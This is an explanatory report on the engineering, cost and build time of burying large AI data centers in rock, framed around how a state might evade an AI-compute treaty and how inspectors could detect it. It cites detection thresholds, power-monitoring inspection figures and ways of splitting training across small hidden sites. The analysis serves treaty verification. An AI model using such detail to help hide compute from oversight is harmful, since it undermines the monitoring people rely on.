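# Excavation Cost and Build Time for Deep Underground AI Data Centers

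## What an underground AI data center contains and how caverns are dug

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Nearly all of them are above ground. A few ordinary data centers operate inside old mines and military bunkers, and for decades engineers have dug much larger rooms in rock for hydroelectric power stations, oil storage and physics experiments. If an international agreement limited AI computing, a state might try to evade it by putting a large data center deep in rock. This would be a serious problem for inspectors if it were cheap and quick, but if a buried site cost many times as much as an ordinary one or took a decade to build, other ways of cheating would deserve more of their attention.

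No such agreement is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs). Groups of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. According to the draft, 10,000 H100s at full speed would reach the training limit in a little over a day, and 100,000 in under three hours. Real training runs take longer because they use chips at perhaps a third to a half of full speed, but one undeclared site of moderate size could still exceed the limit within a week. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements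 on AI*, list proving that nobody has hidden data centers as one of the basic tasks of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that task to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

### What the site must hold

The computers sit in racks, which are steel cabinets a little over two metres tall. The research group Epoch AI says in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that one Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs (the processors that do the AI work), covers about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and expects it to rise a further fourfold by 2027. High density suits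 an underground site because fewer racks need less space, which is expensive to excavate, but the heat they produce must still be removed.

Training spreads one job over thousands of chips, so the network matters as much as the processors. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design for 8,192 GPUs with 256 leaf switches, which connect the servers, and 36 spine switches, which connect the leaf switches. Copper cable between racks works up to about 3 metres and the usual optical links up to about 50 metres, so the racks must stand close together.

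People must also be able to reach the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an estimated one interruption about every half hour (3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000). Common faults require someone to unplug and reseat a connector or clean dust off a fibre. This need for hands-on repair is the main reason Teague and colleagues doubt that anyone would train a large model on the seabed. An underground site therefore needs a resident maintenance crew, with fresh air, lighting, fire protection and a second way out.

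Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, and storage and networking use about 5% each, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses between 7% in the most efficient large sites and over 30% in inefficient ones. Electricity arrives at a substation at high voltage, and transformers there step it down. If the supply fails, batteries carry the load until backup generators start, which usually burn diesel. The plans for one site in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 backup generators, according to Epoch AI.

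To cool the chips, liquid flows through metal plates fixed to them and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. The heat then has to go outdoors. Some sites evaporate water in cooling towers, and others use air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines with fans that pull outside air across hot coils. A third way is to send warm water into a river, which can harm wildlife.

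Equipment that needs outside air is harder to put underground. Chillers and cooling towers need enormous amounts of it, and generators need it to burn fuel and must also vent their exhaust. A substation can operate in a cavern, as it does at many hydroelectric plants, but it is simpler to leave it where the overhead line ends. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features by which its analysts recognise an AI data center from above. If these stay on the surface, the caverns need room only for racks, switches, batteries, the final transformers, pumps and the crew. Protecting them underground as well requires more halls and ventilation shafts.

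### Measures of size

Two measures describe the size of a site. IT load is the electric power drawn by the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW), excluding cooling and power losses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The treaty draft counts it in 16-bit arithmetic, at 989 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI counts it in 8-bit arithmetic, at 1,979 trillion. The two counts agree for any chip that, like the H100, does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and differ for other chips.

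IT load is the better guide to excavation because each new generation of chips gets more computing out of a megawatt. Power figures still need care, since writers quote power at different points in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that for every watt the GPUs draw at peak, the servers containing them draw 1.53 watts, all IT equipment together draws 1.74 and the whole facility draws 2.44. Those ratios come from a newer Nvidia system, but applied to 100,000 H100s, which draw 700 watts each, they would give an IT load of about 122 MW. Teague and colleagues use 150 MW for the same number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow only 10 MW for 10,000 chips, in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The figures therefore range from about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a tolerable spread for estimates of this kind.

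All the worked estimates use three reference sites. The chip counts and totals below are also estimates. They assume 1 to 1.5 kilowatts of IT load per H100 at the small site, 1.5 kilowatts at the other two, and a facility that draws 1.4 times its IT load.

| IT load | Computing it can hold | Power for the whole facility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,000 to 10,000 H100s | 14 MW |
| 150 MW | about 100,000 H100s | 210 MW |
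| 1,000 MW (one gigawatt) | about 670,000 H100s, or more with newer chips | 1,400 MW |

Gigawatt data centers already exist on the surface. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 MW of IT load and the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, and that Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW and the equivalent of about 820,000 H100s.

### Four ways to get the space

The cheapest method in most ground is cut-and-cover, in which builders dig an open pit, put up a strong concrete building in it, and bury it. The overburden, the thickness of rock or soil above an underground space, is then a few metres, or somewhat more if the builders add a mound on top.

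Placing a data center deep underground requires excavating a new cavern, which is a large room in rock rather than a long, narrow tunnel. This is easier in mountains, because a nearly level tunnel into a steep hillside can soon have hundreds of metres of rock above it. On flat land, builders have to descend one metre for every metre of cover.

A converted mine offers space that somebody else has already paid to dig. Room-and-pillar mines are the useful kind, because miners leave columns of rock to hold up the roof, with wide open floors between them. Limestone and salt mines are often dug this way. Mines that follow a narrow vein of ore have crooked passages that are of little use for rows of racks. A buyer of either kind has to accept the mine's depth, location and pillar spacing, as well as a roof that the miners may have meant to last only until they finished working there.

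Converted bunkers already have thick doors and some services, but they are small and few. Semafor reported in February 2025 that three companies were competing for a single facility of 150,000 square feet (14,000 square metres) in Kansas. The best-known converted bunker is probably Pionen, a former civil defence shelter in Stockholm operated by the internet company Bahnhof. In *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, Miller (2026) describes the data bunker as a specialised niche and an expensive solution.

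Interest in underground data centers has grown since March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). A few metres of soil and concrete will protect against storms, shell fragments and drones like these. Protection against heavy ground-penetrating bombs takes many tens of metres of hard rock. States have some reason to fear such bombs, because the treaty draft allows military action against AI hardware as a last resort.

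Depth protects little beyond the equipment underground. Entrances, air shafts, power lines and cooling plant remain at the surface, and an attacker who wrecks the cooling can stop the computers without reaching them. The draft also permits sabotage by cyberattack, which rock does not block. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret buildings, and that method works equally well whether the chips end up in a warehouse or a mountain. A deep site also needs miners, electricians and technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

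### One round of drill and blast

Crews dig most large caverns by drill and blast, repeating rounds of drilling, charging with explosive, blasting, clearing and supporting the rock. Each round starts at a face, the rock surface where a crew is digging. A jumbo, a vehicle with several drilling arms, bores a pattern of parallel holes into the face, typically three to five metres deep. A big face often needs a hundred or more holes. The crew then loads them with explosive and detonators timed to fire a fraction of a second apart.

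The timing of the charges matters because rock breaks properly only towards an open space, and a flat face has only one open side. The first charges therefore surround a few empty holes near the middle and blow out a cavity. Charges further out then break rock into that cavity, ring by ring. Lighter charges along the planned outline leave a smoother wall with fewer fresh cracks, so the wall needs less support.

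Fans clear the fumes before anyone goes back. A machine knocks down loose slabs, and loaders and trucks remove the broken rock, or spoil, which takes up perhaps 50% more space than it did in the ground. Crews then support the opening by drilling steel bolts into the roof and walls, which pin the cracked outer rock to the sound rock behind, and spraying on concrete to hold the surface between the bolts. A geologist inspects the newly exposed rock and may call for more bolts or a shorter next round. The face is now a few metres further in, and the jumbo returns to drill the next round.

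Only one team can work at a face at a time. Drillers wait while loaders fill the trucks, and everyone waits while the fumes clear. Builders therefore open several faces, so that drillers can work at one while loaders clear another. A site's layout, and how early it gives access to more than one face, can matter as much as machine speed.

### From the portal to the finished hall

Before blasting begins, engineers drill boreholes and study the rock cores to decide where to put the halls and how to orient them. Crews then start work at the entrance, called the portal, where they remove soil and weathered rock and bolt the slope above to keep it from collapsing onto traffic.

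Crews dig the access tunnel from the portal, making it big enough for loaded trucks and later for transformers. This can be a large job in itself. A ramp that falls one metre in every eight needs about 960 metres of tunnel to reach a cavern floor 120 metres down. Crews cannot start digging the halls until this tunnel or a shaft reaches them.

Crews excavate a tall hall from the top down, beginning with the top heading, the uppermost slice of the cavern. In a wide hall, they may first drive a pilot tunnel along the middle and then widen it to both sides. Starting at the top keeps the roof within reach of the bolting machines and lets crews secure it before anyone works below. They then remove the remaining rock in benches, which are horizontal steps like those in a quarry. A bench is open at the top and front, so it takes fewer drill holes and less explosive per cubic metre to break than a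 heading, and trucks have more room.

Benches are the cheap part of a cavern to excavate, but a data center benefits less from them than a power station does because it doesn't need the height of a turbine hall. Racks are about two metres high, and a single storey of them needs no great height even with pipes and cables overhead. Much of the excavation is therefore top heading, which is slow and expensive. A builder can dig taller halls and stack several floors in them, but this means supporting higher walls and building more structure inside.

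In good, dry rock, bolts and sprayed concrete can be the permanent surface. Elsewhere, crews add a waterproof sheet and a cast concrete lining, or put up a separate inner building with a roof that catches drips. Finally, crews install the floors, power, cooling, fire protection and cabling, a stage called fit-out. Fit-out can start in one hall while blasting continues in the next if the builder keeps dust and vibration away from the equipment.

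### Why a boring machine seldom helps

Tunnel boring machines press a rotating cutting head against the rock and advance almost continuously. They usually outperform drill and blast on long drives through suitable rock, but they are less suited to excavating rooms. Each machine cuts a circle of fixed diameter, less than 20 metres even for the largest built, and the part of the circle below a flat floor is wasted. The machine turns only in wide curves, so it cannot easily produce a compact group of parallel halls. The builder must also order it, wait for delivery and assemble it on site. Faster boring can make up for that delay over many kilometres of tunnel, but not over a few hundred metres.

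Long, narrow spaces also make the network harder to lay out. The usual optical links reach 50 metres. Within that distance, a switch in a tunnel 10 metres wide has an estimated 1,000 square metres of floor at most, compared with nearly 2,500 in a hall 25 metres wide. Links with a longer reach cost more. Boring machines are still a sensible choice for a long access tunnel or one that carries cooling water.

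### Rock and water

All of this assumes that the rock will stand up. Granite with few cracks can span a wide hall with little more than bolts and sprayed concrete, while crushed or clay-filled rock may need heavy support within hours of each blast, in short rounds and narrow openings. Engineers often grade the difference with the Q-system, which the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute introduced in 1974:

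Q = (RQD ÷ Jn) × (Jr ÷ Ja) × (Jw ÷ SRF)

The first fraction (RQD/Jn) reflects the size of the blocks. RQD is the percentage of a drill core that comes up in sound pieces longer than 10 centimetres, and Jn rises with the number of directions in which cracks run. The second (Jr/Ja) reflects how readily blocks slide, by comparing the roughness of the cracks with the weakness of whatever fills them. The third (Jw/SRF) covers water and stress. A high Q permits wide spans with light support. Scores range from about 0.001 to 1,000, so a typical figure for excavation means little until someone has drilled the site.

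The weight of overlying rock adds roughly 2.7 megapascals of stress for every 100 metres of depth, and the stress concentrates around any opening. Strong rock carries this easily at moderate depth. Much deeper, brittle rock can burst from the walls and soft rock can slowly squeeze inwards, so more overburden can be worse for the people digging beneath it.

Unexpected groundwater is often the worse problem. Below the water table, water pressure rises by about one megapascal per 100 metres of depth, and a blast that opens a crack connected to a large body of groundwater can flood the face. In the Q formula, the water term Jw falls from 1 in dry rock to 0.05 under very heavy inflow, which alone cuts the score by a factor of twenty. Crews drill probe holes ahead of the face. Where they strike water, they inject cement grout to seal the cracks before the next blasting round, and this delays the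 digging. Grout reduces the inflow but rarely stops it, so the finished halls need drains and pumps for as long as they operate, and the pumps need backup power too.

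## Who thinks frontier-scale computing could be buried, and who doubts it

People who write about AI verification disagree about how seriously inspectors should take the possibility of a large data center in deep rock. Some think a rich state could build one if it accepted the cost. Others think a site big enough to rival those of the leading AI companies would be too conspicuous or too expensive. A third view is that a large excavation is the wrong thing to look for, because an ordinary-looking building or many small sites would be cheaper.

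### How big the site has to be

Part of the disagreement is about how large a buried site would have to be. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for limiting AI by agreement. Four of them set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. A site big enough for a training run above the lowest ceiling might be too small for one above the highest.

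The estimates below show how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three totals of training compute. They follow *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) in counting in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI does, and in assuming that training uses 40% of a chip's full speed.

| Site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
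| 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | 1.5 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 150 MW (100,000 H100s) | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 1,000 MW (670,000 H100s) | half an hour | 2 days | 3 weeks |

Four years is probably too long to be worth the trouble, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall puts a number on this with a formula from earlier work at Epoch AI:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

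T is the longest run worth starting, in years. The three g terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes that under a strict agreement these would grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year. The natural logarithms of 1.06, 1.50 and 1.03 add up to about 0.49, so T is about two years. At today's much faster rates, T would be about four and a half months.

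Parshall calculates that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in two years takes roughly 20,000 H100s. At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would need an estimated 20 to 30 MW of IT load. A covert site could therefore exceed even the loosest of these ceilings with a few percent of a gigawatt. A state trying to match the largest commercial sites would need far more power, and people arguing about whether "frontier-scale" computing could be buried often ignore this difference.

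### A rich state and a large budget

Teague and colleagues rank an underground data center as a more likely means of evasion than one on the seabed, mainly because technicians could reach the hardware. They found that power and cooling were manageable under water, because submarine cables routinely carry gigawatts and the sea absorbs the heat. But a failed part in a sealed capsule stays out of use until a ship retrieves the whole capsule. They also note that a state could pass off the digging for an underground site as mining or civil works.

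A seabed site also depends on scarce industries. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure hull. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cable a data center needs. Rock excavation is much more common. Many countries have firms that dig mines, road tunnels and hydroelectric caverns, and a state could use them without foreign help.

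Being better than the seabed is a low standard, though. Highlander, the only company that Teague and colleagues found operating underwater data centers commercially, was running 2.3 MW at its partly submerged Shanghai site in May 2026. A site for 100,000 H100s would need about 65 times as much power. The team worked through the underwater option in detail, down to the number of capsules and the noise of their transformers, but gave the underground option a single paragraph in the conclusion, with no figures for rock, cost or build time. Their ranking is therefore good evidence against training a large model on the seabed, but much weaker evidence for doing it inside a mountain.

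The price of the chips is a better argument for the underground site. The treaty draft values 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost an estimated $3.1 billion, or about $21 million per megawatt of IT load at a 150 MW site. Excavation at $2 million per megawatt would add only about a tenth to that cost. At $20 million per megawatt it would nearly double it, but even that might not stop a government that cared enough about the result.

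Such a government would also have a wide choice of mountains. Epoch AI reports that distance from users matters surprisingly little when companies choose sites for AI data centers, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data take to travel. Companies choose sites where they can get power. Training has no users waiting for answers, so a remote valley with a large power station would do.

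How much risk the state will accept depends on what it expects to win. Parshall gives the condition for a rational evader, which is to cheat only if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government from building. A government that values the resulting AI at nine times the penalty will go ahead if the chance of discovery is below 90%. This is the best reason to take the possibility of an expensive site seriously. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would judge the price and the danger accordingly, so a commercial developer's budget would be a poor guide to what it might spend.

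In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that Beijing Military City could have frontier-scale computing underground. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and edits the China-Russia Report, a newsletter. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people. Beijing Military City is a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) in the city's southwest, with signs of underground construction. Webster argues that its military purpose would explain the guards, that a nearby lake could supply cooling, and that the complex has room to grow. Webster also thinks one huge campus would suit AGI development better than several sites, because chips at separate sites lose time exchanging data.

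These points show that the complex might suit a data center, but not that it has one. Webster, who calls the review preliminary and non-specialist, acknowledges finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and adds that a covert program would try to hide any evidence. That is true, but it means the absence of evidence can't count for much in either direction. The size comparison is also shaky. Webster compares the 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for a campus that Meta plans in Louisiana, but 92 acres is four million square feet, which looks like the floor area of the buildings rather than the area of the land. In any case, surface acreage is a poor guide to how much usable space lies underground.

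### Size as the obstacle

Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful. They judge that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but say that nobody can rule out a hidden one with full confidence. Their evidence comes partly from what large sites look like and partly from counting chips. They also list active concealment among the topics their paper under-investigates.

The visual evidence is strong for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier built by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Their cooling equipment sets the large ones apart. Cooling towers and big water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 10 MW data center is a small building with the cooling plant of a very large one. In the United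 States, just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

Burying a data center would hide the building but not its heat, and the 150 MW site gives off 15 times as much heat as the 10 MW site. The classifier's record doesn't directly apply to buried sites, because its sample consisted of ordinary data centers. But heat is the feature that makes ordinary data centers detectable, and it is also the feature that burial does least to remove.

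Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, analysts could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, because a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 each.

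The trade press tends to be sceptical on commercial grounds. Miller describes data bunkers as a costly niche, which fits a market where almost every customer can rent cheaper space above ground. This shows that burial is rarely profitable, but not that a state would find it impossible. A state that fears inspectors or bombs would be paying for concealment or protection that most companies don't need.

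Delay may be a bigger problem for a state than expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power as 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it tracks, all built or planned by companies in a hurry. The shortest figure is xAI's projection for Colossus 2. An underground builder has to install similar equipment and must excavate the space first. Teague and colleagues put the gap between generations of AI chips at 12 to 18 months, so two extra years of digging could leave a covert site one or two generations behind. A state could avoid this by buying its chips late, but under an agreement, chips would be hardest to get then.

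### Chips, warehouses and small sites

Teague and colleagues rank the cavern below an ordinary industrial building, which they consider easier still because it would need little unusual construction and its deliveries and staff would attract no notice. If they are right, a state would bury its data center only if it wanted something a warehouse couldn't provide, such as protection from attack, or if it thought the cooling and power of a warehouse that size would reveal its purpose.

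A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw an estimated 5 to 7.5 MW, less than the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but could exceed the strictest treaty limit on training in about three days. Sites like this are a more pressing concern than data centers under mountains for an agreement that sets a low limit on training. They are also one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

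Koopmanschap and Barten explain that tracking might work because only a few companies make AI chips and the parts and machines they require. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow each new chip to a monitored data center, and as a last resort governments could halt production. If this succeeded, hidden sites could contain only chips already in circulation when the agreement began, a fixed stock that would slowly become outdated.

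Tracking does nothing about chips that have already gone missing, and an evader might scatter those. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many data centers smaller than 100 MW could together hold significant amounts of AI computing. They might not be able to train one model together, because ordinary training constantly exchanges data between chips. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site, or "island", train its own full copy of the model alone for a while before the islands exchange updates. Parshall ran a simulator of this method and found that splitting the work usually adds little to the computing required, except when there are many islands with little memory and slow connections. This undercuts Webster's argument that a covert program would need a single campus.

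Parshall then asked whether such islands could be detected from their use of the American power grid. The smallest, with 16 H100s, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is as much as 20 households. Most businesses use far more power by day than at night. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only six had demand anywhere near as flat as an AI island's, so an island with its own meter would stand out quickly.

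An island behind the meter of a bigger business is harder to spot, and here Parshall relies on random inspections. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would need about 131 such islands. If k islands lie among N possible hosts, the number of visits that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is approximately

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

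With N at 235,000 and k at 131, this comes to about 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,650 a year. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. If small islands can also be hidden inside much larger businesses, Parshall's figure rises to about 6,700 a year, which is still feasible. A smaller run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 islands, and inspectors would then have to make about 40,000 visits a year.

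Making the islands bigger doesn't help the evader much. One with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could absorb that much power without it being obvious. For a single island of 20,000 chips, which draws 32 MW, the number is around fifty, all in heavily documented industries such as steel and oil refining. Utilities also have experience finding hidden power use. In the early 2010s, British Columbia's power company was losing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year to illegal cannabis growers, at up to about 4,000 sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The company cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power that customers' meters recorded.

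Parshall's results therefore only partly support the idea that small sites are the real danger. Splitting a run makes each site less conspicuous, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find one, and every extra host brings in more people who could talk. Parshall also assumes that the government is looking for cheats on its own territory and can trust the meters, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A large underground site would be most plausible if it generated its own power and the state ran the covert project itself, because the state would then control the meters and the inspectors.

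### How many chips a covert project might have

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, starts from the supply of chips. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to put AI chips in data centers that each can inspect, and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Neither country trusts the other, so *Plan A* estimates how much either could hide.

In their supplement on covert projects, the authors consider a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, against a competent American effort to stop it. They estimate with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their central estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later detects the project.

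*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post whose author contributed some writing to the scenario, reports that the plan is expected to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to a best guess. The post adds that the project would need more than a decade to turn the missing chips into a decisive advantage.

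The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing as Colossus 2 holds. For that to be no more than 1.4% of the world total, the world would have to contain at least 107 million H100-equivalents by the time of the deal, several times the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. With chips of Colossus 2's generation, the diverted hardware would fill a gigawatt site or about eight 150 MW sites. Later chips would need less power. If splitting the work adds as little overhead as Parshall found, the smaller sites would probably be better, since the discovery of one would not end the project.

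Koopmanschap and Barten consider even 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, whereas the central estimate in the *Plan A* supplement is 15 times that. Much of the gap may come from what each figure measures, since a state can divert chips into storage without running them, and stored chips give off no heat. Members of the AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, remain substantially uncertain, and think that further work could improve the estimates a good deal.

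A state has more reason to pay for a hidden underground site when an agreement restricts everyone else's computing more tightly. In *Plan A*, monitored computing keeps growing, so 100,000 hidden chips would be a small number compared with the legal supply. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would end large training runs everywhere, so the same chips could put their owner far ahead.

### The facts in dispute

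Much of this disagreement is about engineering. The volume of rock excavated per megawatt matters most, because both the price and the digging time depend on it. Teague and colleagues are probably right that a rich state could bury computing at this scale if the caverns need to be only a few times larger than the racks, but the doubters have a better case if aisles, pumps, batteries, transformers and the rock left standing between halls multiply the space many times over.

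The chips cost an estimated $21 million per megawatt, so excavation at a small fraction of that cost would not deter anyone who could afford the hardware. A state that badly wanted the site would reconsider only if excavation cost nearly as much as the chips.

Build time could determine whether a state can bury a data center, even if cost doesn't. The diversion the AI Futures Project describes begins one year before the deal, and no tracked gigawatt site on the surface is scheduled to take less than a year. If a large cavern takes several years to dig, the state must either start long before it expects an agreement or keep digging while inspectors watch.

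Using an existing mine or bunker would shorten the build time and might save most of the cost. It is unclear whether enough of them are dry, stable, spacious and close enough to a large power supply to house a data center of 150 MW or more. A state that already had such a mine could start fitting it out immediately, so estimates based on new excavation would overstate its costs and delays.

Heat and power are the hardest issues to judge from the verification literature, because most of it covers surface buildings. If a buried one-gigawatt data center needs power lines and cooling equipment as large as an ordinary data center's, building it deep underground would protect the computers from bombs but do little to keep them secret.

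## How much floor and rock each megawatt needs

Racks take up very little of a data center. Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, draw up to 132 kilowatts, so fewer than eight of them can use a megawatt, and they occupy about 4 square metres. Figures for whole data centers go as high as nearly 500 square metres per megawatt. Other rooms account for most of the difference, and an underground builder can choose to leave some of them on the surface.

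### From the rack up

*EcoStruxure Reference Design 109*, from the power and cooling equipment vendor Schneider Electric, is a ready-made plan for a GB200 data center with 7.4 megawatts of IT load. It has 48 GPU racks at up to 132 kilowatts each and 48 network racks at up to 22 kilowatts each. The racks stand in paired rows, and each pair encloses a 1.8-metre-wide aisle that collects hot air. Liquid removes 87% of the heat from the GPU racks, and fans remove the rest. The hall covers 510 square metres, or 69 per megawatt of IT load, and the racks occupy about a tenth of it.

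The whole data center covers 3,509 square metres, or 475 per megawatt, and the hall takes up a seventh of that. Much of the rest goes to electrical equipment. Four separate chains of switchboards and batteries feed the computers, although three could carry the load. The batteries last five minutes. Two more chains supply the cooling equipment. Tanks hold 57 cubic metres of water to keep the chips cool while the chillers restart. Schneider Electric's overview doesn't break down the space outside the hall, about 3,000 square metres, and some of it may be outdoors.

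A builder who left the generators and chillers on the surface would need less space underground. If the buried electrical rooms take as much floor as the computer hall, and the pumps, corridors, stores and crew rooms take half as much as the hall, the total is an estimated 170 square metres per megawatt (2.5 × 69). The 2.5 multiplier is an assumption, and a builder could reduce it by accepting more risk. For example, a site used only for training could manage with fewer batteries and no spare chain, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut.

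### From whole sites down

Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 2,000 square metres for 10 MW, or 200 square metres per megawatt. They take the figure from Clymer's satellite study, and it covers the building but not the cooling towers beside it.

Parshall allows at least 4,000 square metres for 20,000 H100s and at least another 1,000 for cooling. The site draws 32 MW including cooling, and the computers alone draw about 20 MW. It therefore needs at least about 250 square metres per megawatt of IT load, or 200 without the cooling area. This matches Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, though perhaps not independently, since Parshall draws on their paper for satellite detection.

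The floor area per megawatt is less certain for large campuses. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has announced eight buildings totalling about four million square feet (372,000 square metres). Epoch AI puts the power of each building at 147 MW, the most trustworthy of six estimates that range from 139 to 190 MW. Dividing by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual ratio of facility power to IT load, gives 105 MW of IT load per building and an estimated 440 square metres per megawatt of IT load. The full range of power estimates gives 340 to 470 square metres.

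Meta originally announced its Louisiana campus with the same four million square feet as Abilene, but more than 2 gigawatts of power. If that was facility power, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2, as Epoch AI assumes for the biggest cloud companies, the campus has about 220 square metres per megawatt of IT power, half as much as Abilene.

Abilene's high figure is probably due to cheap land rather than its chillers, which stand outside. A developer who pays little for extra floor will include wide corridors, loading docks, offices and room for the next generation of equipment. Somebody paying to blast rock would leave most of these out. Land area is even less useful as a guide. According to Epoch AI, the Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres, more than nine times the floor area of its buildings.

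The worked estimates therefore use a central value of 200 square metres per megawatt. The low value of 100 allows for a dense computer hall and very little else. The high value of 450 is for a builder who copies a roomy surface data center or puts most of the generators and cooling equipment underground.

### From floor to rock

The volume of rock to excavate is

V = P × A × h × (1 + s)

P is the IT load in megawatts, A is the floor area per megawatt, h is the average height of the halls, and s is the share added for tunnels and shafts. A height of 8 metres leaves room above the racks for pipes, power lines and the duct that returns hot air to the fans, all under an arched roof. The share s covers access tunnels, links between halls, a second way out, and passages for cooling pipes and air. The values for h and s are assumptions, so all the volumes below are estimates.

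| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor per MW | 100 m² | 200 m² | 450 m² |
| Average hall height | 6 m | 8 m | 10 m |
| Share added for tunnels and shafts | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| **Rock per MW** | 780 m³ | 2,400 m³ | 9,000 m³ |
| 10 MW site | 7,800 m³ | 24,000 m³ | 90,000 m³ |
| 150 MW site | 117,000 m³ | 360,000 m³ | 1.35 million m³ |
| 1,000 MW site | 780,000 m³ | 2.4 million m³ | 9 million m³ |

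The high estimate is between eleven and twelve times the low one. Floor area accounts for a factor of 4.5, and height and tunnel share for about 1.6 each. The low and high estimates are less likely than they look, because each requires all three inputs to be at their extremes at once. With height and tunnel share at their central values, the range is 1,200 to 5,400 cubic metres per megawatt.

The formula can underestimate the digging for a small site, because an access tunnel is about the same size whatever the size of the site. A 960-metre ramp to a cavern 120 metres down, with a cross-section of about 50 square metres, requires 48,000 cubic metres of digging. The central estimate for the 10 MW site allows only 8,000 cubic metres for all its tunnels. Replacing that allowance with the ramp raises the total from 24,000 to at least 64,000 cubic metres, or 6,400 per megawatt. A level tunnel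 160 metres long into a hillside would use the whole allowance. At 150 MW the allowance is 120,000 cubic metres, so the same ramp uses less than half of it.

### How wide a roof can be

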